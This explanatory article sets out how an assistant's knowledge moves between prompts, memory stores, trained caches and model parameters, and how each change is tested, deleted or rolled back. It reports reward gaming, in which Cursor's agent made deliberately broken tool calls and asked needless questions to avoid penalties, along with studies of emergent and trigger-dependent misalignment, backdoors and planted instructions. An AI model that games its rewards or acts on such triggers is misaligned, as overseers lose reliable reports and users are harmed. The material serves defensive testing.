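| Memory store | Later sessions under her account, or all customers if the store is shared | Deleting the entry and everything derived from it | Copies in training sets |
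| Training set | The people who prepare and run the training | Deleting the example before training starts | Any model that has already trained on it |
| Parameters | Everyone who uses that copy of the model | An earlier checkpoint, retraining or detaching an adapter | Answers the model has already given, and memories saved from them |

Deleting an entry removes the information completely only if it hasn't already been copied to another path. If the shop copied the entry into a training set on Sunday and the customer asks for deletion on Monday, the shop has to search the training set as well. If training ran overnight, the shop also has to repair the model.

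Ding and colleagues list five properties that a system with persistent state should preserve, including "deletion propagation" and "scope non-expansion". Training a shared model on one customer's memory violates scope non-expansion, because information from one account can then affect everyone's answers. An assistant that starts afresh with every task has both properties automatically.

### Training a prompt into the parameters

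The most direct way to move information from the context to the parameters is context distillation. It uses two copies of the model. The teacher receives a question $q$ together with the context $C$, and the student receives only the question. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta'$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q)\big)\right]$$

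$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 if they are the same. Suppose the teacher has the 14-day rule in its context and gives "14" a probability of 0.95 and "30" a probability of 0.05. If the student starts with 0.02 and 0.98, the difference is about 3.5. Once the student reaches 0.90 and 0.10, the difference is about 0.02, and the shop can drop the rule from its prompt.

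The training questions limit how closely the student can match the teacher, and one fixed update can generally only approximate the effect of a prompt. After training, the rule behaves like any other parameter update, and the shop's request log no longer contains it as a readable line.

### Cartridges: a trained cache for a long document

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora, 2025) uses distillation but doesn't change the model's parameters. It trains a short key-value cache to replace the cache of a long document. In its self-study method, the model reads parts of the document and writes practice conversations about them. Training then adjusts the short cache until the model answers from it much as it would with the document in its context.

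The practice conversations help for the same reason that written-out consequences helped in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. Eyuboglu says in Stanford HAI's *Offline Studying Shrinks the Cost of Contextually Aware AI* that with next-word training on the document alone, "you'd only be able to regurgitate it".

In a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, the ordinary cache for a 100,000-token archive would take up about 52 gigabytes of memory, while a 2,048-token Cartridge would take up 1.1 gigabytes. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that a server could produce 26 times as much text in the same time without losing quality. Training a Cartridge takes a powerful system with several graphics processors, so it is worthwhile only if many requests reuse the Cartridge.

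A Cartridge stays until someone deletes the file, and the software controls whose requests load it, so access rights work as they do for an external store. The shop could make one Cartridge from its help centre for all customers, or one for each customer from their chat history. The conference version by Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) mentions chat histories among the long texts that people ask models about.

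Once the chat history has been trained into a Cartridge, the shop can't selectively delete the sentence about the hospital, because nobody can open the file and find it. The shop would have to delete the whole Cartridge, remove the sentence from the chat history and train a new one, whereas an ordinary key-value cache can be rebuilt with one pass over the text.

### Parameter changes that last for one input or one task

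Test-time training changes the parameters just before the model answers. The model takes one or more training steps on the input $x$, answers with the result, and then the software discards it:

$$\theta_x = \theta - \eta \nabla L(x), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_x}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The next request starts from $\theta$ again. The temporary change comes from one customer's input, so a server that handles many customers at once has to keep a separate $\theta_x$ for each. If it skips a reset, one customer's data could affect the next customer's answer, and the log of the second conversation would contain no text that explains the effect.

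A fast adapter lasts somewhat longer. Software updates it repeatedly during an episode, such as an agent's fifty attempts to fix one order, while the rest of the model does not change. The idea goes back at least to Schmidhuber's "fast weights" in 1992. One set of weights changes with every element of a sequence, and another changes much more slowly. At the end of the episode, the software can discard the adapter. If it keeps the adapter for the next customer, the shop has made an ordinary parameter update from data that nobody selected or checked.

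In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) report a small test of training at the moment of use. They gave Llama-3.2-1B abstract puzzles with a few solved examples. The model solved none with the examples in its context and 10% with test-time training. With SEAL, a method that teaches a model to write useful training material for itself, it solved 72.5%. The researchers had first removed puzzles that were too hard under standard settings, leaving only eight for the final test. The result shows that the choice of training material can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

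### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz and colleagues propose a model that alternates between a wake phase, when it takes in new data, and a sleep phase, when it receives little or no new data and moves what it has recently learned into more stable parameters. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the idea to a wider audience on October 27, 2026.

The model has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000 steps for one block and every 10,000 for the next. An update to the fast block could overwrite something useful, so the model first copies it to the slower block:

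1. The training program calculates the fast block's new parameters but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small low-rank component, much like an adapter, to the slower block. It trains only this component, so that the model with the new fast block behaves like the model before the update.
3. It applies the fast block's update, clears any components that earlier sleep phases added to that block, and switches on the new one.

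In this example, the model goes through these steps ten times before the slower block has an update of its own.

A second stage, called dreaming, resembles SEAL. The model writes practice texts about what it has learned. The training program tests them on isolated copies of the model, using temporary adapters, and rewards the model for texts that improve results. While the model writes, the software also switches on randomly chosen components to mix in knowledge that seems unrelated.

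In one experiment, the model trained on 200 encyclopedia passages and then answered 974 questions without seeing the passages again.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 43.2% |
| Sleep framework without dreaming | 36.2% |
| Full sleep framework | 46.2% |

Dreaming, which rewrites the material, accounted for 10 of the 14 points gained. Even with the full framework, the model incorrectly answered more than half the questions about passages it had trained on.

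The method did better at keeping skills apart. A model that learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang from its context, one after the other, lost most of what it had gained. With three stages of consolidation, it did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning and Cartridges both forgot at least one of the languages. On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-8B gained between 0.9 and 5.4 points, and about one point of the gain came from the added components.

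The second step makes deletion harder because the new component trains on text that the model generates. If the fast block had learned about the customer's hospital stay, the model could write that fact into its own training material in different words. Deleting her original message wouldn't remove the reworded version, and searching the training records for her message might find nothing. The new component is also part of the model, so everyone who uses that copy gets it unless the operator runs a separate copy for each customer.

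Google uses "dreaming" for training parameters, OpenAI for rewriting saved memories, and Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) for organising an agent's memory and correcting mistakes in it. An operator therefore can't tell from the word alone which path changes.

| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | The parameters | Until later training, rollback or retirement of the model | Everyone who uses that copy |
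| Cartridge | A separate trained cache | Until someone deletes the file | Anyone whose requests load it |
| Test-time training | A temporary version of the parameters | One input | The person who sent the input |
| Fast adapter | A small set of added parameters | One episode, unless the software saves it | The people in that episode |
| Sleep framework | Fast blocks and additions to slower ones | Across many updates, as knowledge moves to slower blocks | Everyone who uses that copy |

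### A new model every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already trains the editor's built-in programming agent, Composer, on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that Cursor can release an improved Composer "as often as every five hours". Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights by reinforcement learning, and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version. In a comparative trial with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

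Cursor had earlier used the approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified form of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

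$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to stay silent when $p$ is below 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Training on live feedback also reinforces behaviour that nobody wanted. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A shop that rewarded its assistant for satisfied customers could have a similar problem, because the assistant could learn to approve refunds requested after the deadline, which tend to satisfy customers.

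All users of a model version share its parameters, although Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* promises that the company will not train on customer data when "Privacy Mode" is on. When it is off, the company may train on code, prompts and editor actions.

In its entry in Slack's app directory, Cursor promises to remove users' data from its systems on request, "including databases and backups". Removing the data's influence from the model would be harder. Going back to the version from before a week-old interaction would mean discarding every later version, since each is built on the one before. If Cursor released a version every five hours, that would be up to 33 versions. A single interaction probably has little influence, though, because the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch.

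### The case for and against consolidation

Xu and colleagues argue that agents need some way to train experience into their parameters. A skill learned this way works even when a search of external memory would have missed the relevant note, and it takes up no room in the context. They compare this training to the way the brain is thought to move memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex during sleep.

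Shorter contexts also save money if the shop makes enough requests. Suppose a training run and its tests cost $600, and dropping 1,000 tokens from the prompt saves $0.0003 per request. The shop breaks even after 2 million requests. At 10,000 requests a day, that takes 200 days, and the refund rule may change before then.

Once a model has been trained on information from a readable record, the record no longer controls the model's behaviour, and a planted or private entry that an employee could have deleted becomes hard to remove. Training can also damage the model's other abilities, and it may teach less than it seems to. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Ye and colleagues in which 90% of the parameter changes from supervised fine-tuning contributed nothing to the model's knowledge.

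Their answer is to consolidate selectively. Raw records, personal details and facts that soon go out of date should stay in an external store. By that standard, the shop should never train on the hospital entry, and the 14-day rule is a poor candidate too. A better one is the habit of checking the purchase date before promising a refund. For whatever the shop does consolidate, Xu and colleagues propose four safeguards:

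- **Recorded origins.** Every training example carries a record of the conversation it came from. The shop can then find all examples that descend from the hospital conversation, provided the memory service kept the link when it wrote its summary.
- **Versioned checkpoints.** The shop saves the model before each consolidation, so it can undo a bad one.
- **Blocking tests.** Software stops a release if the model gets worse at its work, forgets earlier skills or becomes easier to attack. A backdoor can pass such tests if none of them contains its trigger.
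- **Separate adapters.** Each customer group or task gets its own adapter, which the shop can switch off without touching the rest.

Xu and colleagues describe these as requirements, not guarantees, and say that making them reliable at scale is an open research problem. Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on repairing derived state or on whether a repair holds once the system resumes learning.

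That matters because rolling back only the model can fail to fix the problem permanently. If the shop restores last month's checkpoint but leaves the late-refund entry in its training set, the next training run will teach the model the exception again. The error can also spread from the model to the memory service. While the faulty model was in use, it may have promised late refunds to other customers, and the memory service may have saved those promises. The shop therefore has to pause training, clean the memory store and the training set, and restore the checkpoint before letting the system learn again.

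### Can an outsider detect the crossing?

If the shop rents its model, it can't see what the provider trains on. Major providers say that, by default, they don't train on documents that business customers supply. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outside auditor could detect a provider breaking such a promise by using the documents in reinforcement learning.

The usual audit plants a random string in a document and checks whether the model later assigns that string a higher probability. It hardly worked here, with an AUC of 0.54, because reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model behaves and rarely makes it memorise a text. The researchers therefore tried to teach the model a behaviour instead. Their auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and asks questions meant to elicit an odd pattern in the answer, such as a row of emojis or a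 signature in capitals. The auditor then rates answers with the pattern higher, but only when the marker is present.

If the provider trains on the documents as well as the questions, answers and ratings, the model can learn to connect the marker with the pattern. If it leaves the documents out, the marker never enters the training. To find out, the auditor takes new documents $d$, makes a second version $d^{*}$ of each with the marker, and measures how much the marker raises the probability of the pattern $m$:

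$$s = \text{average of } \big[\log p(m \mid d^{*}, q) - \log p(m \mid d, q)\big]$$

Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models on each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without. Planted examples made up 1% of the training data. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of the models trained without the documents, the audit correctly flagged 67% of the models trained with them on question answering (AUC 0.756) and 60% on meeting summaries (AUC 0.762). The 67% figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 33% to 77%.

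The signal was weak because much of it was lost during training. The reward model, which learns from the ratings and scores answers during reinforcement learning, strongly preferred the pattern when the marker was present, but only 17% to 23% of that preference reached the final model. On question answering, $s$ was about 0.08, so the marker made the pattern only about 8% more likely. The signal vanished when planted examples made up less than 0.1% of the data.

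A determined auditor could reach 1%, since published reinforcement learning datasets contain roughly 31,000 to 144,000 interactions, and 1% is 310 to 1,440. But those interactions must pass the provider's filtering, and the auditor needs access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers. The experiment used models of about 2 billion parameters and didn't test a real provider.

A positive result would also be weak evidence by itself. In the experiment, half the models had been trained on documents, so 87% of the models flagged on question answering were true positives. If only 50 out of 1,000 providers broke their promise, the audit would flag about 34 of them along with 95 honest providers, so only 26% of the flagged providers would have broken it. A provider can also keep its promise about documents and still train on private details, because the answers it keeps may contain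 them.

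## What must be tested after each kind of change?

After the shop changes its return period, an employee can ask the assistant how long customers have to return a lamp. If it answers "14 days", the change has worked for that question. The shop also needs to test the other answers that the change could have affected, and if it used fine-tuning, that could be any answer the assistant gives.

### Testing a prompt

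Customers ask about refunds in thousands of ways, and the shop can try only some of them. If the assistant fails on a share $p$ of these wordings, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen ones all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the assistant answers 20 out of 20 test questions correctly, it could still be failing 14% of the time, while 300 out of 300 lowers that limit to about 1%. Both figures hold only if the test questions are a random sample of what customers write. Old customer messages are a better source than 300 questions written by one language model, which would probably resemble each other.

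The shop should also test the rule in short and long conversations. Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the position of the relevant text, because models often make less use of text in the middle of a long context. If the software summarises long chats, some tests should continue after the first summary. Other tests should include a hostile document, such as a supplier's page that contains an instruction for AI assistants to promise refunds at any time.

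A prompt can also make unrelated answers worse, as happened with Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short. So the shop needs to run its usual questions about delivery and warranties with the new prompt too.

### Testing a store

When an assistant with a store gives a wrong answer, the cause could be the search or the model. Zhang and colleagues propose asking the same questions with no retrieval, with retrieval from a fixed collection, and with live retrieval. Suppose the shop's assistant answers "30 days" with no retrieval, "14 days" with a fixed copy of the store, and "30 days" with the live one. The model uses the new article when the search returns it, so the shop should look for the fault in the live store or its search. If the assistant answers "14 days" even with no retrieval, the shop can't use that question to tell whether the store works.

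Changing an entry requires more than one kind of test. Chu's hospital-records experiment used four kinds of event, which the shop could adapt.

| Event | The shop's version | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a document | Withdraw an article published by mistake | The assistant stops using it |
| Revoke a document when another supports the same fact | Delete one of two articles that give the 14-day rule | The assistant still says "14 days" |
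| Replace a document | Change 30 days to 14 | The new rule appears and other answers stay the same |
| Add a document that the task may not use | Import a supplier's own return terms | The answer doesn't change |

The last test is easy to forget. In a development run with eight patients, Qwen2.5-7B never listed a drug from the forbidden record when it reread the documents, but it did so for two to four patients, depending on the method, when it worked from derived memories. A later run with 20 patients didn't confirm the difference, so the evidence that memory makes the problem worse is weak.

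A store also needs tests that run over several sessions and with more than one account. The tester tells the assistant something in one session, checks what the memory service wrote, and asks a related question in the next session. The tester then logs in as another customer and tries to retrieve the information. Finally, the tester deletes it and searches for it in summaries and profiles.

Rollback needs its own test because an agent can repeat an action after an operator restores a checkpoint. Ding and colleagues describe work by Zheng and colleagues in which the agent writes a slightly different request the second time, so the outside service treats it as new. The shop should restore its system in the middle of a refund and check that the customer gets the money only once.

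### What recall benchmarks miss

LoCoMo and LongMemEval are benchmarks for long-term memory. LoCoMo consists of long conversations between two people over many sessions, with questions about what they said and when. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's earlier chats with an assistant. Some ask about facts that the user later changed, and others have no answer in the chats, so the assistant should say it doesn't know.

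These are useful tests of whether an assistant can find and combine old information. LongMemEval could catch an assistant that keeps using a customer's old address. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked, since the model may have guessed it or learned it earlier. Ding and colleagues cite a paper by Flynt that makes this criticism of LoCoMo-style tests and scores retrieval separately.

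Agents can also recall an instruction without obeying it. Zhou and colleagues, whose work the same survey covers, found that agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when they had recalled them. Jung and colleagues tested whether an update also changed the entries that depended on it, and current systems scored only 3%.

Ding and colleagues mainly criticize recall benchmarks for not checking whether the assistant was allowed to use an entry, whether the entry's source was trustworthy, or whether a deletion request had reached every copy. An assistant could get a perfect score by recalling a card number that the customer had asked it to forget.

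### The Always-On Evaluation Protocol

Ding and colleagues designed the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP) to test these points. Each case is a series of events that the system receives one at a time. In one case, a user saves a billing value, the system restarts and receives the same write again, a colleague proposes a different value, and the owner then asks for deletion. A recall test might check only the final value, but AOEP also fails the system if the deleted value survives in a summary or if someone changed the value using an expired permission.

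Besides its text, each event includes a key that identifies repeated writes, the current version number of the permissions, a trust level for the source, and links to entries that it replaces or contradicts. At the end, the tester asks neutral questions and reconstructs the state of the memory from the answers. A fixed program then scores the result, because a language model judge could miss a subtle violation.

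The protocol scores duties and leaks separately. Duties include recording a deletion, blocking an action whose permission has expired, and reporting a conflict. The leak checks look for deleted values, information from outside the user's scope, and untrusted text that the system now treats as an instruction. The pilot exposed the systems to nine kinds of fault.

| System | Duties met, out of 15 | Leak checks passed, out of 41 | All checks passed, out of 92 |
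|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies AOEP's rules | 15 | 41 | 92 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 | 77 |
| Each of three stores that keep the full text | 7 | 40 | 83 |
| Imitation of Mem0 that extracts facts | 4 | 38 | 77 |
| Mem0 software, run locally | 3 | 36 | 73 |

A system with no memory gets a higher total score than Mem0, so the two kinds of check need separate scores. The three full-text stores searched for entries in different ways but got identical results. Better search didn't help because none of the stores recorded permissions or conflicts.

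One of the longer cases resembles the shop's situation, combining a rule for approving refunds, a chat message that tries to redirect the money, an outdated retry and a request to delete a payment card. Over three such cases, the reference program met all nine duties, the full-text stores met four and the imitation of Mem0 met two.

The reference program does well because it implements the same rules that the test checks, while the other systems lack the fields those rules require. Their low scores are therefore partly a result of the test's design. Ding and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and don't use it to rank products. They haven't tried adding the missing fields to a system like Mem0, which would show whether extracting facts is itself a problem. For the shop, AOEP is most useful as a list of what its memory software should record.

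### Fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour

A parameter change needs much broader tests, because fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on 5,400 programming examples with insecure code, and trained matching copies on secure code. They asked both versions to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and killing them.

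In GPT-4o, the training increased misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on a general test and by 23.1 points on a deception test. The effect was less reliable in 12 open models, appearing in both training runs for only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, and in one run for three others. A developer who tests a single training run could therefore miss the effect, or blame the data for a result that another run wouldn't reproduce.

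Misalignment has causes other than insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made it misaligned. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Correct answers in the same fields didn't have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment.

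*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three models gave misaligned answers to questions outside their training subject. The rate was 26.8% after medical fine-tuning, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports.

Training on seemingly harmless data may still harm a model. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports a 5.88% rate of misaligned answers after training on unusual aesthetic preferences. But only 918 of the 1,200 answers were coherent enough to count, so the training may have damaged the model more generally.

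### One misalignment score can hide the damage

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models after fine-tuning each on 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour appears at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

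$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

If deception rises from 60% to 80%, for example, the shift is 0.5, because the rate has risen by half of the remaining distance to 100%.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. A small model can therefore be vulnerable, even though Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect only in very large ones. Part of Ministral's high score may come from a loss of ability. The adapter changed the attention part in only 16 of Qwen's 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect on that model, which could explain its near-zero score.

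Earlier studies usually gave each model a single score, based on as few as eight questions. That score was a reasonable guide to the overall amount of damage but often did not show what kind it was. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the usual questions across the eight models but shifted discrimination by an average of 0.18. A shop that tested only for violent or power-seeking answers might release an assistant that had started to treat customers unequally.

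### Clean results can depend on the wording of the test

A model that passes standard tests after corrective training may still be misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 200 good examples, after which their tests no longer detected misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) followed insecure code with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Their models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a question contained cues from the programming data.

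Mixing good and bad examples had a similar result. When between 20% and 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the researchers added a system prompt asking for each answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the model trained with 90%.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be an everyday word. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

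This behaves like a backdoor, although nobody has to plant it. A developer who knows the training data can look for such cues by adding the data's subjects and formatting to the safety questions. An attacker's trigger is much harder to find, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers. Tests therefore can't replace controls on who supplies training data and what the assistant is allowed to do.

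Stopping training early can reduce the risk. Schreiber and Goldstein saved several checkpoints during each run. Seven runs developed emergent misalignment, and in five of them, a checkpoint saved before it appeared had already learned at least 90% of the task. But on adversarial prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so the shop should test a promising early checkpoint as thoroughly as a final one.

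### The same kind of examples in a prompt

Bad examples in the context can also cause misalignment without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports and then asked it about other subjects. Fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as documents. The rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports when the same text appeared as an assistant's earlier answers.

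These figures are close to the 34.5% and 27.3% measured after fine-tuning on finance and sports, but the models and questions were different, so the similarity doesn't show that the two paths are equally risky. The effect also varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 had a smaller gap of 10.9 points for finance, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had none.

Liu and colleagues traced the effect to the suggestion that the model should continue the pattern. In one test, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0% when the researchers presented the harmful advice as documents but asked the model to follow the advice's style and attitude. The same request had no effect when the documents contained safe advice. Two such attacks had succeeded 40% to 56% of the time, but they failed in all 105 attempts for each subject when a system message described the material as untrusted evidence. The researchers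 didn't try attacks designed to get around that message.

An operator should test the exact format the software uses to present examples, documents and old conversations to the model. Copying a few reckless replies into the prompt as examples of good service could affect answers on other subjects.

### Taking the lesson away

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system has learned something or is looking it up in its notes. Xu and colleagues propose a test to distinguish the two. An agent works in one field for many sessions, meeting each concept separately, and then has to answer questions that combine the concepts in new ways. For example, the shop's assistant might learn one rule about sale items and another about gifts, then have to answer a question about a gift bought in a sale.

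The test compares four systems built on the same model. One retrieves past cases, one retrieves written rules, one is trained on its experience, which updates its parameters, and one combines retrieval with training. All four get the same number of examples and the same limits on computation, tokens, response time and storage. The tester asks the questions once normally and once with the relevant case or rule withheld.

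Suppose the untrained model gets 40% of the combined questions right. The retrieval system might score 85% with its notes and 40% without them, while the trained model scores 75% with or without them. These numbers are invented, since Xu and colleagues haven't run the test. With these results, retrieval would have given customers better answers, while training would have produced a skill that no longer depended on the notes.

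The shop shouldn't choose its system by the score without notes. A retrieval system is supposed to lose the old behaviour when someone deletes an entry, which is what the shop wants for an outdated refund rule. Equal budgets are also hard to define, because the training cost per request depends on how many requests the test includes.

### When does a system need testing again?

An assistant with memory can change between releases. Ding and colleagues describe an audit by Dash and colleagues of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which software had created without the user asking. If a shop tests its assistant with an empty memory in January, customers in June will be using a different system from the one it tested, even though the model and prompt are the same.

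Memory entries from harmless tasks can also make an agent less safe. The survey of self-evolving agents by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment in which this happened to web-based and physical agents. An agent may keep a shortcut because it worked, then use it where it is dangerous. The survey recommends testing agents repeatedly as they accumulate experience, and again after a repair. Blocking one harmful action doesn't prove that its cause has been removed from memory.

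Current rules only partly address this. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", broadly a change that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider defined and documented in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

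For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead set a threshold based on computing power. A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. This threshold is meant for assigning legal duties and is a poor guide to what needs testing. Fine-tuning on 5,400 programming examples can make a model misaligned while using far less computation than the threshold, and a new prompt or memory entry requires no training at all.

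AI companies' safety frameworks have used other triggers for testing. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for new tests after a large increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also covered major new features that made an earlier risk report out of date. Launching a memory service could meet OpenAI's condition, but a memory store that fills slowly would not meet it on any particular day.

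The shop could write a similar plan in advance, allowing routine edits to help articles after a short test but requiring the full set of tests when it changes the model, the search or the sources that may write to memory. It could also test a copy of the live memory store every month alongside an empty one. If only the copy fails, the shop knows to check its entries.

### A release checklist for the 14-day rule

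The shop should set its pass marks before it sees the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to explain away a bad result, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts.

| Check | Prompt | External memory | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule work? | Ask 300 real customer questions, in short and long chats and in every app with its own prompt | Ask with no retrieval, a fixed copy and the live store, then again in a later session | Ask with no refund text in the context, and include reversed questions such as "Which products have a 14-day return period?" |
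| Did anything else change? | Run the usual questions about other subjects | Look for entries that still say 30 days and check answers that should have stayed the same | Compare with the old model on other subjects, on several kinds of harmful behaviour and on leaks of private data |
| Can someone misuse it? | Include documents with planted instructions | Plant a false article and a false memory, and try to read one customer's entries from another account | Check where the training data came from, and add its subjects and formatting to the safety questions |
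| Can the shop undo it? | Restore the old prompt and end open chats | Delete the entry and everything derived from it, then restore a snapshot and check that deleted entries stay deleted and no refund is paid twice | Load the old checkpoint, or detach the adapter, and repeat the tests |
| When should it test again? | When the prompt, the model or the format of inserted documents changes | Every month, and when the model, search or memory service changes | Before releasing any new version, including a quantised one |
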